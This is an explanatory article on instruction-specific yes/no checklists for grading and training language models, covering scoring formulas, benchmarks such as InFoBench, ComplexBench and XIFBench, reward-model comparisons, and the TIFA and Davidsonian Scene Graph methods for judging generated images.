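# Instruction-specific checklists for evaluating and training language models

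## What an instruction-specific checklist is and how it becomes a score

An instruction-specific checklist is a set of yes/no questions about whether a response meets a particular instruction. Each question, called an item, covers a single requirement, such as a length limit, a banned word, or a required topic. Researchers use the answers to measure how well language models follow instructions, to train them to do it better, and to show them what to fix in a draft.

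The usual alternative to an instruction-specific checklist is to grade every response on the same criteria, whatever the instruction. UltraFeedback, for example, has a model rate each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, object that this approach assumes a fixed set of criteria can be comprehensive. In their definition, every requirement on a checklist is a yes/no question, the answer depends on the particular response, and a response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes.

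A checklist can also cover a whole dataset, such as a list of questions about coherence that applies to every summary in a collection. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), which introduces a software library for making and scoring checklists, calls this kind "corpus-level" and a checklist for a single input "instance-level". A corpus-level checklist is a finer-grained version of fixed criteria, so only the instance-level kind is instruction-specific.

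### Scoring a response about Paris

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, a paper on training with checklists, give a small example: "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word 'travel'." It yields three items:

1. Does the response have exactly three bullet points?
2. Is every bullet point about Paris?
3. Does the response avoid the word "travel"?

Suppose a model responds with three bullet points, on the Louvre, the Seine and the Métro, and the last one praises the Métro as the cheapest way to travel. The checklist answers are yes, yes and no. The pass rate is the share of items answered yes, here 2/3. Strict success is 1 if every item passes and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.

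Some requirements matter more than others, so Viswanathan and colleagues have the model that writes the checklist give each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. The weighted pass rate is sum(w·pass)/sum(w), where pass is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. If the bullet count and the topic each have a weight of 100 and the banned word has a weight of 50, the response above scores (100 + 100 + 0)/250 = 0.8. A response with four bullet points about Paris and no "travel" has the same unweighted pass rate, 2/3, but a weighted one of (0 + 100 + 50)/250 = 0.6. Strict success doesn't use the weights and is 0 for both responses. The weights are only an estimate of what the user cares about, and a user who bans a word may care about that most.

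A reward of 2/3 for the Métro response is partial credit, which distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless answer but also rewards a response that broke the instruction. Dash and colleagues fall between partial credit and strict success in one of their training schemes. They give a response that passes every check a reward of 1, and any other response its pass rate times a factor β. The Métro response would get 1/3 with β at 0.5, and setting β to 0 makes the scheme the same as strict success.

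The two scores can be far apart over a whole benchmark. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 820 instructions with one to five constraints, adding one at each level of difficulty. Its "soft satisfaction rate" is the average pass rate, and its "hard satisfaction rate" is the share of responses with strict success. Viswanathan and colleagues ran FollowBench on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. With one constraint the two rates are necessarily equal, and both were 87.4%. With five constraints the soft rate was 79.0%, but the hard rate was only 54.4%. If the model had met each of the five constraints independently 79% of the time, the hard rate would have been lower still, at about 31%. The failures must therefore tend to fall in the same responses.

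Checklist results can be averaged over instructions or over items. If one instruction has two items that both pass and another has eight items of which four pass, the mean of the two pass rates is 0.75. The share of all ten items that pass is only 0.6, because the longer checklist counts for more. Zhou and Tan's library reports both figures.

### Who answers the items

A judge (a language model with a grading prompt) or a checking program can answer each item. In Dash and colleagues' experiments, the judge prompt contains the instruction, the response and a single checklist question, and it tells the judge to output only "yes" or "no". Grading all the items in one call takes less compute, and Zhou and Tan support both this and grading one item per call. Viswanathan and colleagues have their judge score each item from 0 to 100, and they average 25 such scores for each item to reduce noise.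 The weighted formula works the same way with these scores in place of zeros and ones.

Programs are well suited to checking requirements about the form of a text. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built entirely from such requirements. Its 541 prompts draw on 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify. These types include the number of bullet points and the absence of forbidden words, so a program could check the first and third Paris items. The second item, whether every bullet point is about Paris, needs a judge.

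Even a program can be wrong about what the user meant. Zhou and colleagues describe an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has done what the user wanted, yet a simple text match fails because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. They therefore report a second, "loose" accuracy, which also accepts a response if it passes after the program strips out formatting marks, the first line or the last line. The loose version makes mistakes in the other direction, since cutting a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit. (IFEval's "strict" accuracy is simply the one without this clean-up. It isn't strict success, which corresponds to IFEval's prompt-level accuracy: in 2023 GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the single requirements but satisfied all of them on only 76.9% of the prompts.)

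Viswanathan and colleagues grade some checklist items with both a language-model judge and code. Language models are poor at tasks like counting letters, so a model writes a Python function for an item wherever it is confident that code can check the requirement exactly. In its prompt's examples, code can check whether a text contains any Arabic, since Arabic characters occupy known ranges of the character table, but not whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams and a final exam, because there are too many ways to phrase that. Where a function exists, they convert its result to 0 or 100 and average it with the judge's score, so an item that fails the exact check can still earn up to half its points.

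### What makes a good checklist

For a response to count as acceptable exactly when every answer is yes, the checklist must be comprehensive, because bad responses can pass if a requirement is missing. Without the third item, the response that recommends the Métro for travel scores 2 out of 2. The instruction must also entail every item, a property that Viswanathan and colleagues call naturalness. Otherwise, good responses can fail for not meeting a requirement the user never made. Dash and colleagues give "Is the response engaging?" as a spurious item for the Paris instruction. With that item added, a dry answer that fully follows the instruction would score only 3/4.

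They also want each item to be objective, meaning its answer doesn't depend on the grader's taste, and atomic, meaning it covers one aspect of the response, so that checking is easier and fewer bad responses slip through. They want to avoid rewarding bad responses because earlier research on reinforcement learning found that a reward given by mistake often does more harm than one withheld by mistake.

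For the Paris instruction, Dash and colleagues list "Does the response mention Paris and use three bullet points?" as a faulty item. It isn't atomic, so a response with four bullet points about Paris gets a no, which loses the credit for staying on topic and doesn't show which half failed. The item is also laxer than the two it replaces, since one mention of Paris is enough. Splitting too far causes a different problem. If "exactly three" is split into "at least three" and "at most three", the same four-bullet response scores 3/4 instead of 2/3. The way a checklist divides an instruction therefore implicitly weights its requirements. Most checklists in Dash and colleagues' training runs are longer than this one, at five to eight items, so they leave more room for such effects.

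These properties can conflict. If the user wants a funny tone, a comprehensive checklist needs an item about humour, and it is hard to see how that item could be objective. Zhou and colleagues cite this kind of request as one with an unclear standard, and IFEval avoids the problem by excluding such requests. Dash and colleagues concede that subjective tasks may not break down into separate pass-or-fail items.

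### Training methods and rival graders

In evaluation, the scores on many instructions are combined to measure a model, as in InFoBench, a benchmark with human-written checklists. In revision, the model uses the failed items rather than the score. For example, a no on the third Paris item identifies the word to remove. In training, the score becomes a reward, as in Viswanathan and colleagues' reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). Checklists are then an alternative to reward models and whole-response judgments.

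A reward model is a language model retrained to give any response a single number, called a reward. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard recipe. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model until the response they prefer tends to get the higher reward. Under the usual formula, the predicted probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is exp(r1)/(exp(r1) + exp(r2)), where r1 and r2 are the two rewards. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so a one-point lead always means a probability of about 73%.

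RewardBench, the benchmark in that paper, tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses above the worse one. ArmoRM, which ranked first in the paper, chose the better response in 96.9% of ordinary chat comparisons but only 76.8% of the hard ones, which include polished responses to an instruction subtly different from the one in the prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

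In a whole-response judgment, a judge sees the instruction and the response but no checklist. The judgment can be a yes or no, a number, or a preference between two responses. AlpacaEval uses preferences. A judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the score is the model's win rate. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which does much the same with 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous models' answers.

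A single overall verdict can reflect qualities that nobody asked for, such as length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Surely most of that gap doesn't reflect real differences in content, though some of it may. They fitted a statistical model to estimate what the judge would have preferred if the two responses had been equally long, and this correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of models, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

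There are two common ways to train on checklist scores, whatever their source. One uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In RLCF, the model being trained, called the policy, writes two responses, and the one with the higher weighted checklist score becomes the chosen response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the policy's starting point, without a separate reward model. DPO ignores how far apart the two scores were.

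Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the scores themselves. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, eight in Dash and colleagues' runs, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. This makes partial credit important. If none of the eight responses meets every requirement, strict success gives them all 0, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Pass rates would still separate a response that meets two of the three Paris items from one that meets only one.

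## InFoBench, an evaluation built on human-written checklists

Researchers used checklists to compare models before they used them for training. InFoBench, a benchmark from January 2024, is an early example, and later work on training, including RLCF, has used it to measure progress. Qin, Song and colleagues (*INFOBENCH*, 2024) built it because they saw problems with the usual ways of grading responses. Comparing N models in pairs takes about N² comparisons, and a single overall score doesn't show why a response earned it.

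### How experts wrote the items

The benchmark has 500 instructions and 2,250 yes/no questions. About half of the instructions (252) form the Easy Set, which draws on an earlier collection and averages 18 words and 2.7 questions per instruction. One instruction is to write a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. Its three questions are whether the text is a questionnaire, whether it is for hotel guests, and whether it would help them write reviews. Graders can easily disagree about what counts as helpful. Qin and colleagues also found the Easy Set too simple to separate modern models.

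InFoBench's Hard Set has 248 instructions across 72 subject areas, with an average of 59 words and 6.3 checklist items each. A typical instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. Its checklist has eight items, three of which concern the summary: whether there is one, whether it has two sentences, and whether it captures the reviews. Graders must answer no to an item about something missing from the response, so ten perfect reviews with no summary score 5/8.

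A subject expert wrote each instruction and its items, and a second expert checked them. An instruction entered the benchmark only when both agreed that it was natural and that its items were atomic and clear. The team also gave each item up to three labels for the type of constraint:

- content, such as a topic to discuss
- linguistic, such as Victorian English
- style, such as a respectful tone
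- format, such as a sonnet
- number, such as three arguments

Content accounts for 65% of the labels in the Easy Set but 40% in the Hard Set. Number labels increase from 8 in the Easy Set to 411 in the Hard Set.

### The decomposed requirements following ratio

InFoBench's metric, the decomposed requirements following ratio (DRFR), pools all the items in the benchmark and gives the share that pass:

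DRFR = Σ r(i, j) / Σ m(i)

Here m(i) is the number of items for instruction i, and r(i, j) is 1 if the response to that instruction passes item j and 0 if it doesn't. The first row of the table repeats the earlier example of a two-item and an eight-item instruction and adds strict success, which is 1/2 because the model followed only one of the two instructions completely. The other rows show different results on the same two instructions.

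| Items passed | DRFR | Average pass rate | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 and 4 of 8 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0 of 2 and 6 of 8 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 1 of 2 and 8 of 8 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A DRFR of 0.60 is possible whether the model followed the short instruction perfectly or ignored it. The average pass rate weights the two instructions equally, so one failure on the two-item checklist lowers it as much as four failures on the eight-item checklist. Strict success gives the same score to a response that misses one item and a response that misses all eight.

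The choice of metric affects InFoBench's ranking of models. The Hard Set has half of the instructions but 69% of the items, so it has more weight in DRFR than the Easy Set. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored 82.9% on the Easy Set and 87.9% on the Hard Set, and its overall DRFR of 86.4% put it third among six models. Weighting the two sets by their number of instructions would lower its score to 85.4% and move it down to fifth, behind Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 70B.

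### Tests against human graders

Qin and colleagues tested whether checklists make grading more consistent, using five models' responses to 50 instructions, 25 from each set. Three experts in natural language processing gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, then answered the checklist items. For each pair of responses to the same instruction, the team determined which response, if either, each expert's grades favoured. They measured the experts' agreement on these verdicts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.284 with overall scores and 0.532 with checklists. The gain was larger on the Easy Set (0.241 to 0.537) than on the Hard Set (0.302 to 0.493), although the team singles out the Hard Set in its introduction.

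The experts always gave the overall scores first, so that the checklist items wouldn't influence those scores. But they then knew the responses better by the time they reached the checklist, which may explain some of the gain. Consistent graders also aren't necessarily accurate, since three people with the same list may all overlook whatever it leaves out.

The team then compared cheaper graders with the experts, treating the experts' majority answer to each item as correct. Three crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, graded each response.

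| Grader | Cost | Time | Items matching the experts | Pairwise verdicts matching | Pairwise verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $1,416 | 24 hours | 100% (by definition) | 100% | 0% |
| Crowd workers | $187.50 | 36 hours | 84% | 51.6% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 1 hour | 89% | 59.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 was cheaper, faster and more accurate than the crowd workers. It agreed with the experts on 89% of items but only 59% of pairwise verdicts. Most of the mismatched verdicts involved ties, which a single wrong item can create or break. GPT-4 rarely preferred the response that the experts thought was worse, so it is more reliable for ranking models over many instructions than for choosing between two similar responses.

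GPT-4 answered the checklist questions one at a time, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. This worked better than asking all the questions together or asking each in its own conversation. The prompt contained the response and any input text but not the instruction, because the team expected the questions to cover everything the instruction required.

Qin and colleagues also examined GPT-4's mistakes on items where the experts largely agreed with each other. In all six examples they print, GPT-4 answered yes when the correct answer was no. For instance, it accepted a 17-character string as having exactly 20 characters, and a grid of six rows and three columns as six by six. In another example, the response to a request for an eviction notice was little more than a copy of the request, but GPT-4 still answered yes when asked whether the notice included the tenant's name. A judge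 that never sees the instruction may have trouble noticing that a response merely repeats it.

When Qin and colleagues regraded the whole benchmark with a newer version of GPT-4, the six models kept the same order, but every score fell by about 4 to 6 points. They call the new scores "marginally lower", but the drop is larger than the 2.3 points that separated second place from fifth under the old judge, so it would be a mistake to compare DRFR figures from different judges.

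In the original grading, GPT-4 led with a DRFR of 89.4%, and all six models did worst on number and linguistic constraints. These scores are dated, but some of the benchmark's limits still matter to anyone who reuses its method. People graded responses to only a tenth of the instructions. The benchmark is hard to enlarge because its checklists are written by hand. The items cover what an instruction explicitly requests, not whether the response is true or harmless. DRFR also gives every item the same weight and scores it separately, even when some items matter more than others or make sense only if another item passes.

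### Weighting items by their place in a tree

*TOWER* (Ziems, Zhang and Jiang, 2024) kept InFoBench's items but changed their weights. It used GPT-4-Turbo to arrange each checklist as a tree, with the most basic requirements at the root and refinements below. An item's weight is 1 divided by its level. For a request for a warm letter from a parent to a child, "Is the generated text a letter?" could be at level 1 with a weight of 1, and the item on whether the letter is warm and supportive at level 2 with a weight of 1/2. A warm, supportive poem would pass only the second item, so its pass rate would be 1/2 unweighted and 1/3 weighted.

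To check whether the weights reflect what people care about, Ziems and colleagues asked four students to rank the items of each instruction by importance. They compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The students' rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, and the tree weights had a correlation of 0.72 with the students' rankings. Two simpler methods did much worse. When GPT-4-Turbo scored each item's importance from 1 to 5, the correlation was 0.28, and when it ranked the items directly, 0.13. (Unweighted items had a correlation of -0.02, but that is uninformative, since equal weights don't rank anything.)

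The direct-scoring result is a reason to be cautious about RLCF's 0-to-100 importance weights, which also come from a model's direct estimates. It isn't decisive, because RLCF uses a finer scale and a different prompt.

The tree weights changed some model scores considerably. Mixtral 8x7B rose from 53.4% to 60.2% because it met basic requirements much more often than detailed ones, and GPT-3.5-Turbo overtook Llama 3 70B. Ziems and colleagues also sampled several responses from models, picked the cases where TOWER and DRFR differed most, and asked people which response was best. People agreed with TOWER 68% of the time. The choice of weights presumably matters less in ordinary cases, where the two scores are closer.

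### Items that depend on one another

Even with tree weights, the warm poem gets some credit for being warm, although the instruction didn't ask for a poem. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces ComplexBench, which gives an item no credit if a prerequisite item fails. Some question-based methods for grading generated images similarly count a question about an object's colour only if the object is there. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 hand-written items, originally in Chinese and with an English version.

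Besides plain lists of constraints, ComplexBench includes two structures that create dependencies. In a chain, the model must do several tasks in order. In a selection, it must follow one of several branches depending on a condition. For example, an instruction might ask for a description of a painting in English if the painting contains an animal, and in Chinese otherwise. The *Mona Lisa* contains no animal, so a response in English has followed the wrong branch.

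The judge or a program first answers every item independently. An item q then keeps its yes only if every item it depends on also has a yes:

r′(q) = r(q) ∧ r(p) for every p in Dep(q)

In a chain, the items for each task depend on the items for the task before it. In a selection, the items for a branch depend on whether the model chose that branch. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an article and then a French translation of the summary in under 50 words. A short French text based on a false summary passes two of the three items, but the dependency rule reduces its score to 0. DRFR then pools the adjusted answers as usual.

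This seems right for the translation, which is useless if the summary is wrong. It is less clearly right for one of Wen and colleagues' example chains, which asks for the year the *Mona Lisa* was painted, then the background to its creation, then its impact. Because these items are linked, a response that gets the year wrong would also lose credit for an accurate account of the background.

To test the dependency rule, Wen and colleagues asked people to compare 500 pairs of responses, drawn from five models' answers to 200 instructions. ComplexBench's scores agreed with people's verdicts at a rate of 0.614 with the rule and 0.574 without it. A judge that gave each response a score from 1 to 10 reached 0.512, so the checklist accounts for more of the improvement than the rule does.

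ComplexBench also uses code to check items that a program can decide, which made up 17% of the items in the test. A model first extracts the relevant part of the response, such as the summary that a word limit applies to, and a program then checks it. This raised agreement with people on those items from 82.0% to 95.4%. Over all items, agreement rose only from 85.6% to 87.8%, because most still needed the judge.

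GPT-4 scored highest of the 15 models in the original evaluation, at 0.800 overall. It scored 0.881 on plain lists of constraints but 0.675 on instructions that combined chains and selections. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which counts an early mistake against later items in a chain but not in a plain list.

A model can also choose the right branch by luck. Wen and colleagues therefore wrote groups of instructions that differed only in their conditions, so that each branch was correct in one version. They counted a model as successful on a group only if it met every requirement in every version. GPT-4 succeeded on just 14.9% of the groups with nested conditions.

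Some failures remain hard to interpret. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model might respond to a ComplexBench instruction with "I am still learning about this question". The score doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or couldn't follow the instruction.

### Automatic extraction in six languages

To reduce the effort of writing checklists by hand, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to build *XIFBench*. GPT-4o proposed constraints for existing test instructions, worked one to five of them into each instruction, and extracted yes/no checklist items from the result. After people removed unclear instructions, the benchmark had 93 simple instructions and 465 harder ones. Google Translate then produced versions in Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

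The items stay in English for every language. The judge, also GPT-4o, receives the English instruction and items along with the translated instruction and the response, so it applies the same questions to a Swahili response as to an English one. To make this possible, Li and colleagues left out requirements that don't carry over between languages, such as capital letters, alliteration and word counts.

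Two people checked the items for a sample of 60 instructions. They found that 99.8% of the items reflected something the instruction explicitly stated and that 95.9% were atomic. The checklist was complete for 93.3% of the instructions and missed a requirement for about four of the 60, so GPT-4o was much more likely to leave out a requirement than to invent one. The check on the translations was weaker because the annotators weren't native speakers of Russian, Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. The team relied on GPT-4o and on translating the instructions back into English. By this measure, at most 1.4% of the requirements in any language had a faulty translation.

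Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o's answers to the items agreed with people 94.7% of the time, from 92.3% in Swahili to 96.8% in Chinese. Its overall scores from 1 to 10 agreed only 60.9% of the time when the researchers took any score above 5 to mean that the response met every requirement. The annotators saw GPT-4o's decisions and comments before saying whether they agreed, which probably made them more likely to accept its answers. The cut-off of 5 is very lenient for judging whether a response meets every requirement, so the 60.9% figure also needs some caution.

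### Where newer models stand

XIFBench reports both the pooled pass rate, which is the same as DRFR, and strict success. The table gives both as percentages for four of XIFBench's nine models.

| Model | English, pooled | English, strict | Swahili, pooled | Swahili, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.6 | 76.9 | 90.8 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.3 | 78.1 | 89.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.7 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 34.8 |
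| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 59.9 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

In English, the two best models have almost equal pooled scores, and Gemini leads only on strict success. The small Qwen model trails GPT-4o by only 6 points on the pooled score but by 17 on strict success. In Swahili, Qwen fails almost completely on both measures.

These scores are from early 2025, and Li and colleagues left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 because of cost, so the scores are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026. Researchers still use the older benchmarks. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) includes InFoBench and DRFR in its tests of reasoning models, and *IF-RewardBench* (2026) takes 21 instructions from InFoBench and 38 from ComplexBench to test judges.

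InFoBench's original setup probably can't rank today's best models reliably. GPT-4 failed only about 11% of items in the first evaluation, and the judge's answers differed from the experts' on 11% of items in the human comparison. For a stronger model, many of the recorded failures could be judging errors, and the judge could also miss real failures. A better judge would help, but its scores wouldn't be comparable with those from 2024.

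## TIFA and the Davidsonian Scene Graph, yes/no questions for generated images

Ten months before InFoBench, researchers were already grading generated images with questions specific to each prompt, written by a language model instead of experts. A text-to-image model given the prompt "A photo of three dogs" can produce an excellent-looking picture that contains only two dogs. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed *TIFA* to measure how faithful an image is to its prompt, regardless of how good it looks.

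The common automatic measure at the time was CLIPScore. It uses CLIP, a model that converts texts and images into lists of numbers, to compute the cosine similarity between the prompt's list and the image's. CLIP is poor at counting and at tracking which property belongs to which object, so CLIPScore often misses the errors that matter here. Its scores are also hard to interpret. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. A list of questions avoids both problems if the questions can be answered reliably.

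### From prompt to score in TIFA

TIFA uses three models in turn. The first, GPT-3, takes the prompt and 15 hand-made examples of the task. In a single completion, it extracts the prompt's elements, assigns each to one of 12 categories such as colour or counting, and writes two questions about each. The questions are a mix of yes/no and multiple choice. For example, the elements of "A photo of three dogs" are "photo", "three" and "dogs". For "three", GPT-3 writes "are there three dogs?", with the expected answer yes, and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.

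The second model, UnifiedQA, answers questions about text. TIFA uses it to check the questions against the prompt, without the image. UnifiedQA answers each question twice, once with the answer choices and once without them. TIFA keeps a question if the first answer matches GPT-3's and the second shares enough words with it (a word-level F1 score above 0.7). This removes questions whose expected answer doesn't follow from the prompt. Human reviewers judged only seven of 1,000 remaining questions unreasonable. However, the filter can't detect elements of the prompt that GPT-3 missed, and it may remove the only questions about an element that GPT-3 did identify.

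The third is a VQA model, which sees the image and answers the remaining questions. The default is mPLUG-large. It writes a free answer, and TIFA selects the choice closest in meaning. The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones:

faithfulness(T, I) = (1/N) Σ 1[A_VQA(i) = A(i)]

T is the prompt, I is the image, N is the number of questions, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score is an unweighted pass rate. If the filter keeps all six questions about the three dogs, a photo of two dogs fails both questions about the number and scores 4/6.

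Hu and colleagues also published a fixed benchmark, TIFA v1.0, so that different teams could compare their generators on the same questions. It has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, or 6.3 per prompt, and about two-thirds of the questions are yes/no. 2,000 of the prompts are captions of real photographs from the COCO dataset. The others come from earlier collections of test prompts and include things that are hard to find in a photograph, such as a blue apple. A generator's overall score is the average of its scores on each prompt, so prompts with more questions don't count for more, whereas in InFoBench they do.

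The separate questions showed where the generators of 2023 failed. Versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, did well on animals, colours and materials but poorly on shapes, counting and spatial relations. Scores fell quickly once a prompt named more than five objects, animals or foods. The real COCO photographs scored about the same however many things their captions named, which suggests that the generators, rather than the VQA model, caused most of the fall.

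### TIFA's agreement with people

To test the score, Hu and colleagues collected human ratings of 800 images made by five generators from 160 of the prompts. Two people rated each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the text. Spearman's correlation between these ratings and TIFA was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. Methods that caption the image and compare the caption with the prompt reached at most 0.34. TIFA's correlation depended on the VQA model, but was still 0.49 with the weakest of the five tested.

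If an object was missing from an image, raters had to treat its properties and actions as missing too. TIFA's formula has no such rule, so an image without a dog could still earn credit for the dog's colour.

The VQA model is a source of error. People answered 1,029 of the multiple-choice questions on 126 images, and mPLUG's answers matched theirs 84.5% of the time. The least accurate model, ViLT, matched 76.1%. More accurate models also produced TIFA scores that correlated more strongly with scores from human answers (0.77 for mPLUG and 0.61 for ViLT).

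Hu and colleagues then looked at the questions that images failed. With mPLUG, the VQA model was at fault in less than 25% of these cases, and the image was wrong in the rest. They take this as support for the method, and it is, but only for failed questions. The analysis leaves out questions that an image passed when it should have failed, and later tests found many of those.

### What the Davidsonian Scene Graph repaired

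Cho and colleagues, a team that included TIFA's first author, found several faults in the questions themselves. They published a replacement in October 2023, the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired them to break a sentence into simple propositions. They wanted the questions to have four properties:

- **Atomic.** "Is there a blue motorcycle?" asks about two facts, so a no could mean a missing motorcycle or a red one.
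- **Complete, with nothing invented.** The questions should cover everything in the prompt and nothing else.
- **Unique.** "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" test the same fact, which then counts twice.
- **Valid.** "Is the motorcycle blue?" makes no sense if there is no motorcycle. VQA models often answer yes anyway.

The first two are close to the properties that Viswanathan and colleagues later required of text checklists. TIFA deliberately violated uniqueness by writing two questions for every element, which Hu and colleagues hoped would make the score less sensitive to wording. It probably does, but if the filter removes one of an element's questions, that element counts half as much as one that keeps both.

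DSG generates its questions in three steps, each with its own prompt to a language model (PaLM 2 in the main experiments). For "a red dog on a blue sofa", the steps work as follows:

1. The model breaks the prompt into tuples, which are short lists that each state one fact. An object has one part, as in (dog) and (sofa). A property has two, as in (dog, red) and (sofa, blue). A relation has three, as in (on, dog, sofa). A feature of the whole image, such as bright lighting, also has one part.
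2. The model turns each tuple into a yes/no question with the expected answer yes.
3. The model lists which tuples depend on which. The dog's colour depends on the dog, and "on" depends on both the dog and the sofa.

Cho and colleagues also tried a single prompt for all three steps, but a separate prompt for each step worked better. With separate prompts, they could give the model more than 20 worked examples per step, instead of fewer than ten in total.

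Suppose a generator draws a blue sofa with a red cushion on it and no dog. The VQA model correctly answers no when asked whether there is a dog, but answers yes to every other question.

| Question | Depends on | VQA answer | Answer after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a dog? | none | no | no |
| 2. Is there a sofa? | none | yes | yes |
| 3. Is the dog red? | 1 | yes | no |
| 4. Is the sofa blue? | 2 | yes | yes |
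| 5. Is the dog on the sofa? | 1, 2 | yes | no |

The plain score is 4/5, which is far too high for a picture without its main subject. DSG changes the answers to the "red" and "on" questions to no, because both depend on the dog being there, and the score falls to 2/5. ComplexBench later applied the same rule to text. Cho and colleagues also tested a version that drops the dependent questions, which here would leave questions 1, 2 and 4 and a score of 2/3.

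The dependency rule magnifies the error when the VQA model gets the first question wrong. If the image does show a red dog on a blue sofa, the correct score is 5/5. If the model fails to recognise the dog, the score is 4/5 without the rule and 2/5 with it. The questions at the top of the graph therefore need the most reliable answers. They ask whether an object is present, which VQA models are comparatively good at.

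### Tests of the questions

Cho and colleagues compared DSG's questions with those of TIFA and VQ²A, another automatic question generator. Experts judged the questions for 30 prompts, and GPT-3.5 checked the uniqueness of the questions for all 160 prompts from TIFA's human study.

| Property | Who judged | TIFA | VQ²A | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Experts, 30 prompts | 78.5% | 3.9% | 96.5% |
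| Unique | Experts, 30 prompts | 65.4% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| Unique | GPT-3.5, 160 prompts | 73.4% | 79.8% | 90.5% |

VQ²A did badly on the first test because it asks open questions such as "A human is right to what?", and any object on the person's left would be a valid answer. The expert figures come from few prompts but are probably more trustworthy than GPT-3.5's. For a prompt about an ostrich standing on a couch, GPT-3.5 treated "Is the ostrich standing?" and "Is the ostrich on the couch?" as duplicates, apparently because their wording is similar.

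To test coverage, three experts independently wrote out the facts in each prompt. On the 30 prompts, DSG's questions covered all of these facts, and 92.2% of the questions matched one of them. On the 160 prompts, GPT-3.5's questions covered 96.0% of the facts, and 98.3% of the questions matched one. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in how finely to divide a scene, but a few were real faults. For example, when a prompt described giraffes gathered in "their enclosure", DSG asked whether the enclosure belongs to the giraffes, which can't be determined from an image.

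The experts accepted every dependency in the 30 prompts. An automatic check accepted 99% of those in the full set, but it only tested whether the thing in the first question also appeared in the dependent one.

### Whether better questions give better scores

Cho and colleagues then collected new human ratings for images from the same 160 prompts and repeated the comparison with three VQA models. The table gives Spearman correlations with the ratings.

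| VQA model | TIFA questions | VQ²A questions | DSG questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-large | 0.352 | 0.212 | 0.463 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.460 | 0.426 | 0.442 |
| PaLI | 0.431 | 0.207 | 0.571 |

CLIPScore's correlation was 0.276. DSG with PaLI, a Google model, was the best combination. With InstructBLIP, however, TIFA's questions did slightly better than DSG's despite their duplicates, so cleaner questions don't guarantee a better score. (TIFA's correlations are lower here than in its own paper partly because different people rated the images.)

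The dependency rule barely changed these correlations. PaLI's was 0.571 with the rule and 0.570 without it. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the images, and an image with a missing object presumably ranks low either way.

The rule mattered much more for single questions. Cho and colleagues had people answer the questions for images from three generators, and PaLI's answers matched the human answers 73.8% of the time with the rule and 65.2% without it. Part of this gain comes from the set-up, because the annotators could mark a question as invalid when its object was missing. Still, the answers with the rule are a better guide to which requirement an image failed. ComplexBench reports a larger benefit for overall scores, but it compared pairs of text responses, where the rule can change more answers because the tasks form long chains.

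Agreement on single questions also varied greatly by topic. PaLI matched people on 82.6% of questions about whole objects and 83.6% of those about colour, but only 67.4% of those about counts. On questions about writing inside the image, it matched them only 13.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. It almost always answered yes if the image contained any text, whatever the text was. In some of these cases, people were stricter than the question required, such as wanting a sign meant to read "no dogs" to have those words and no others.

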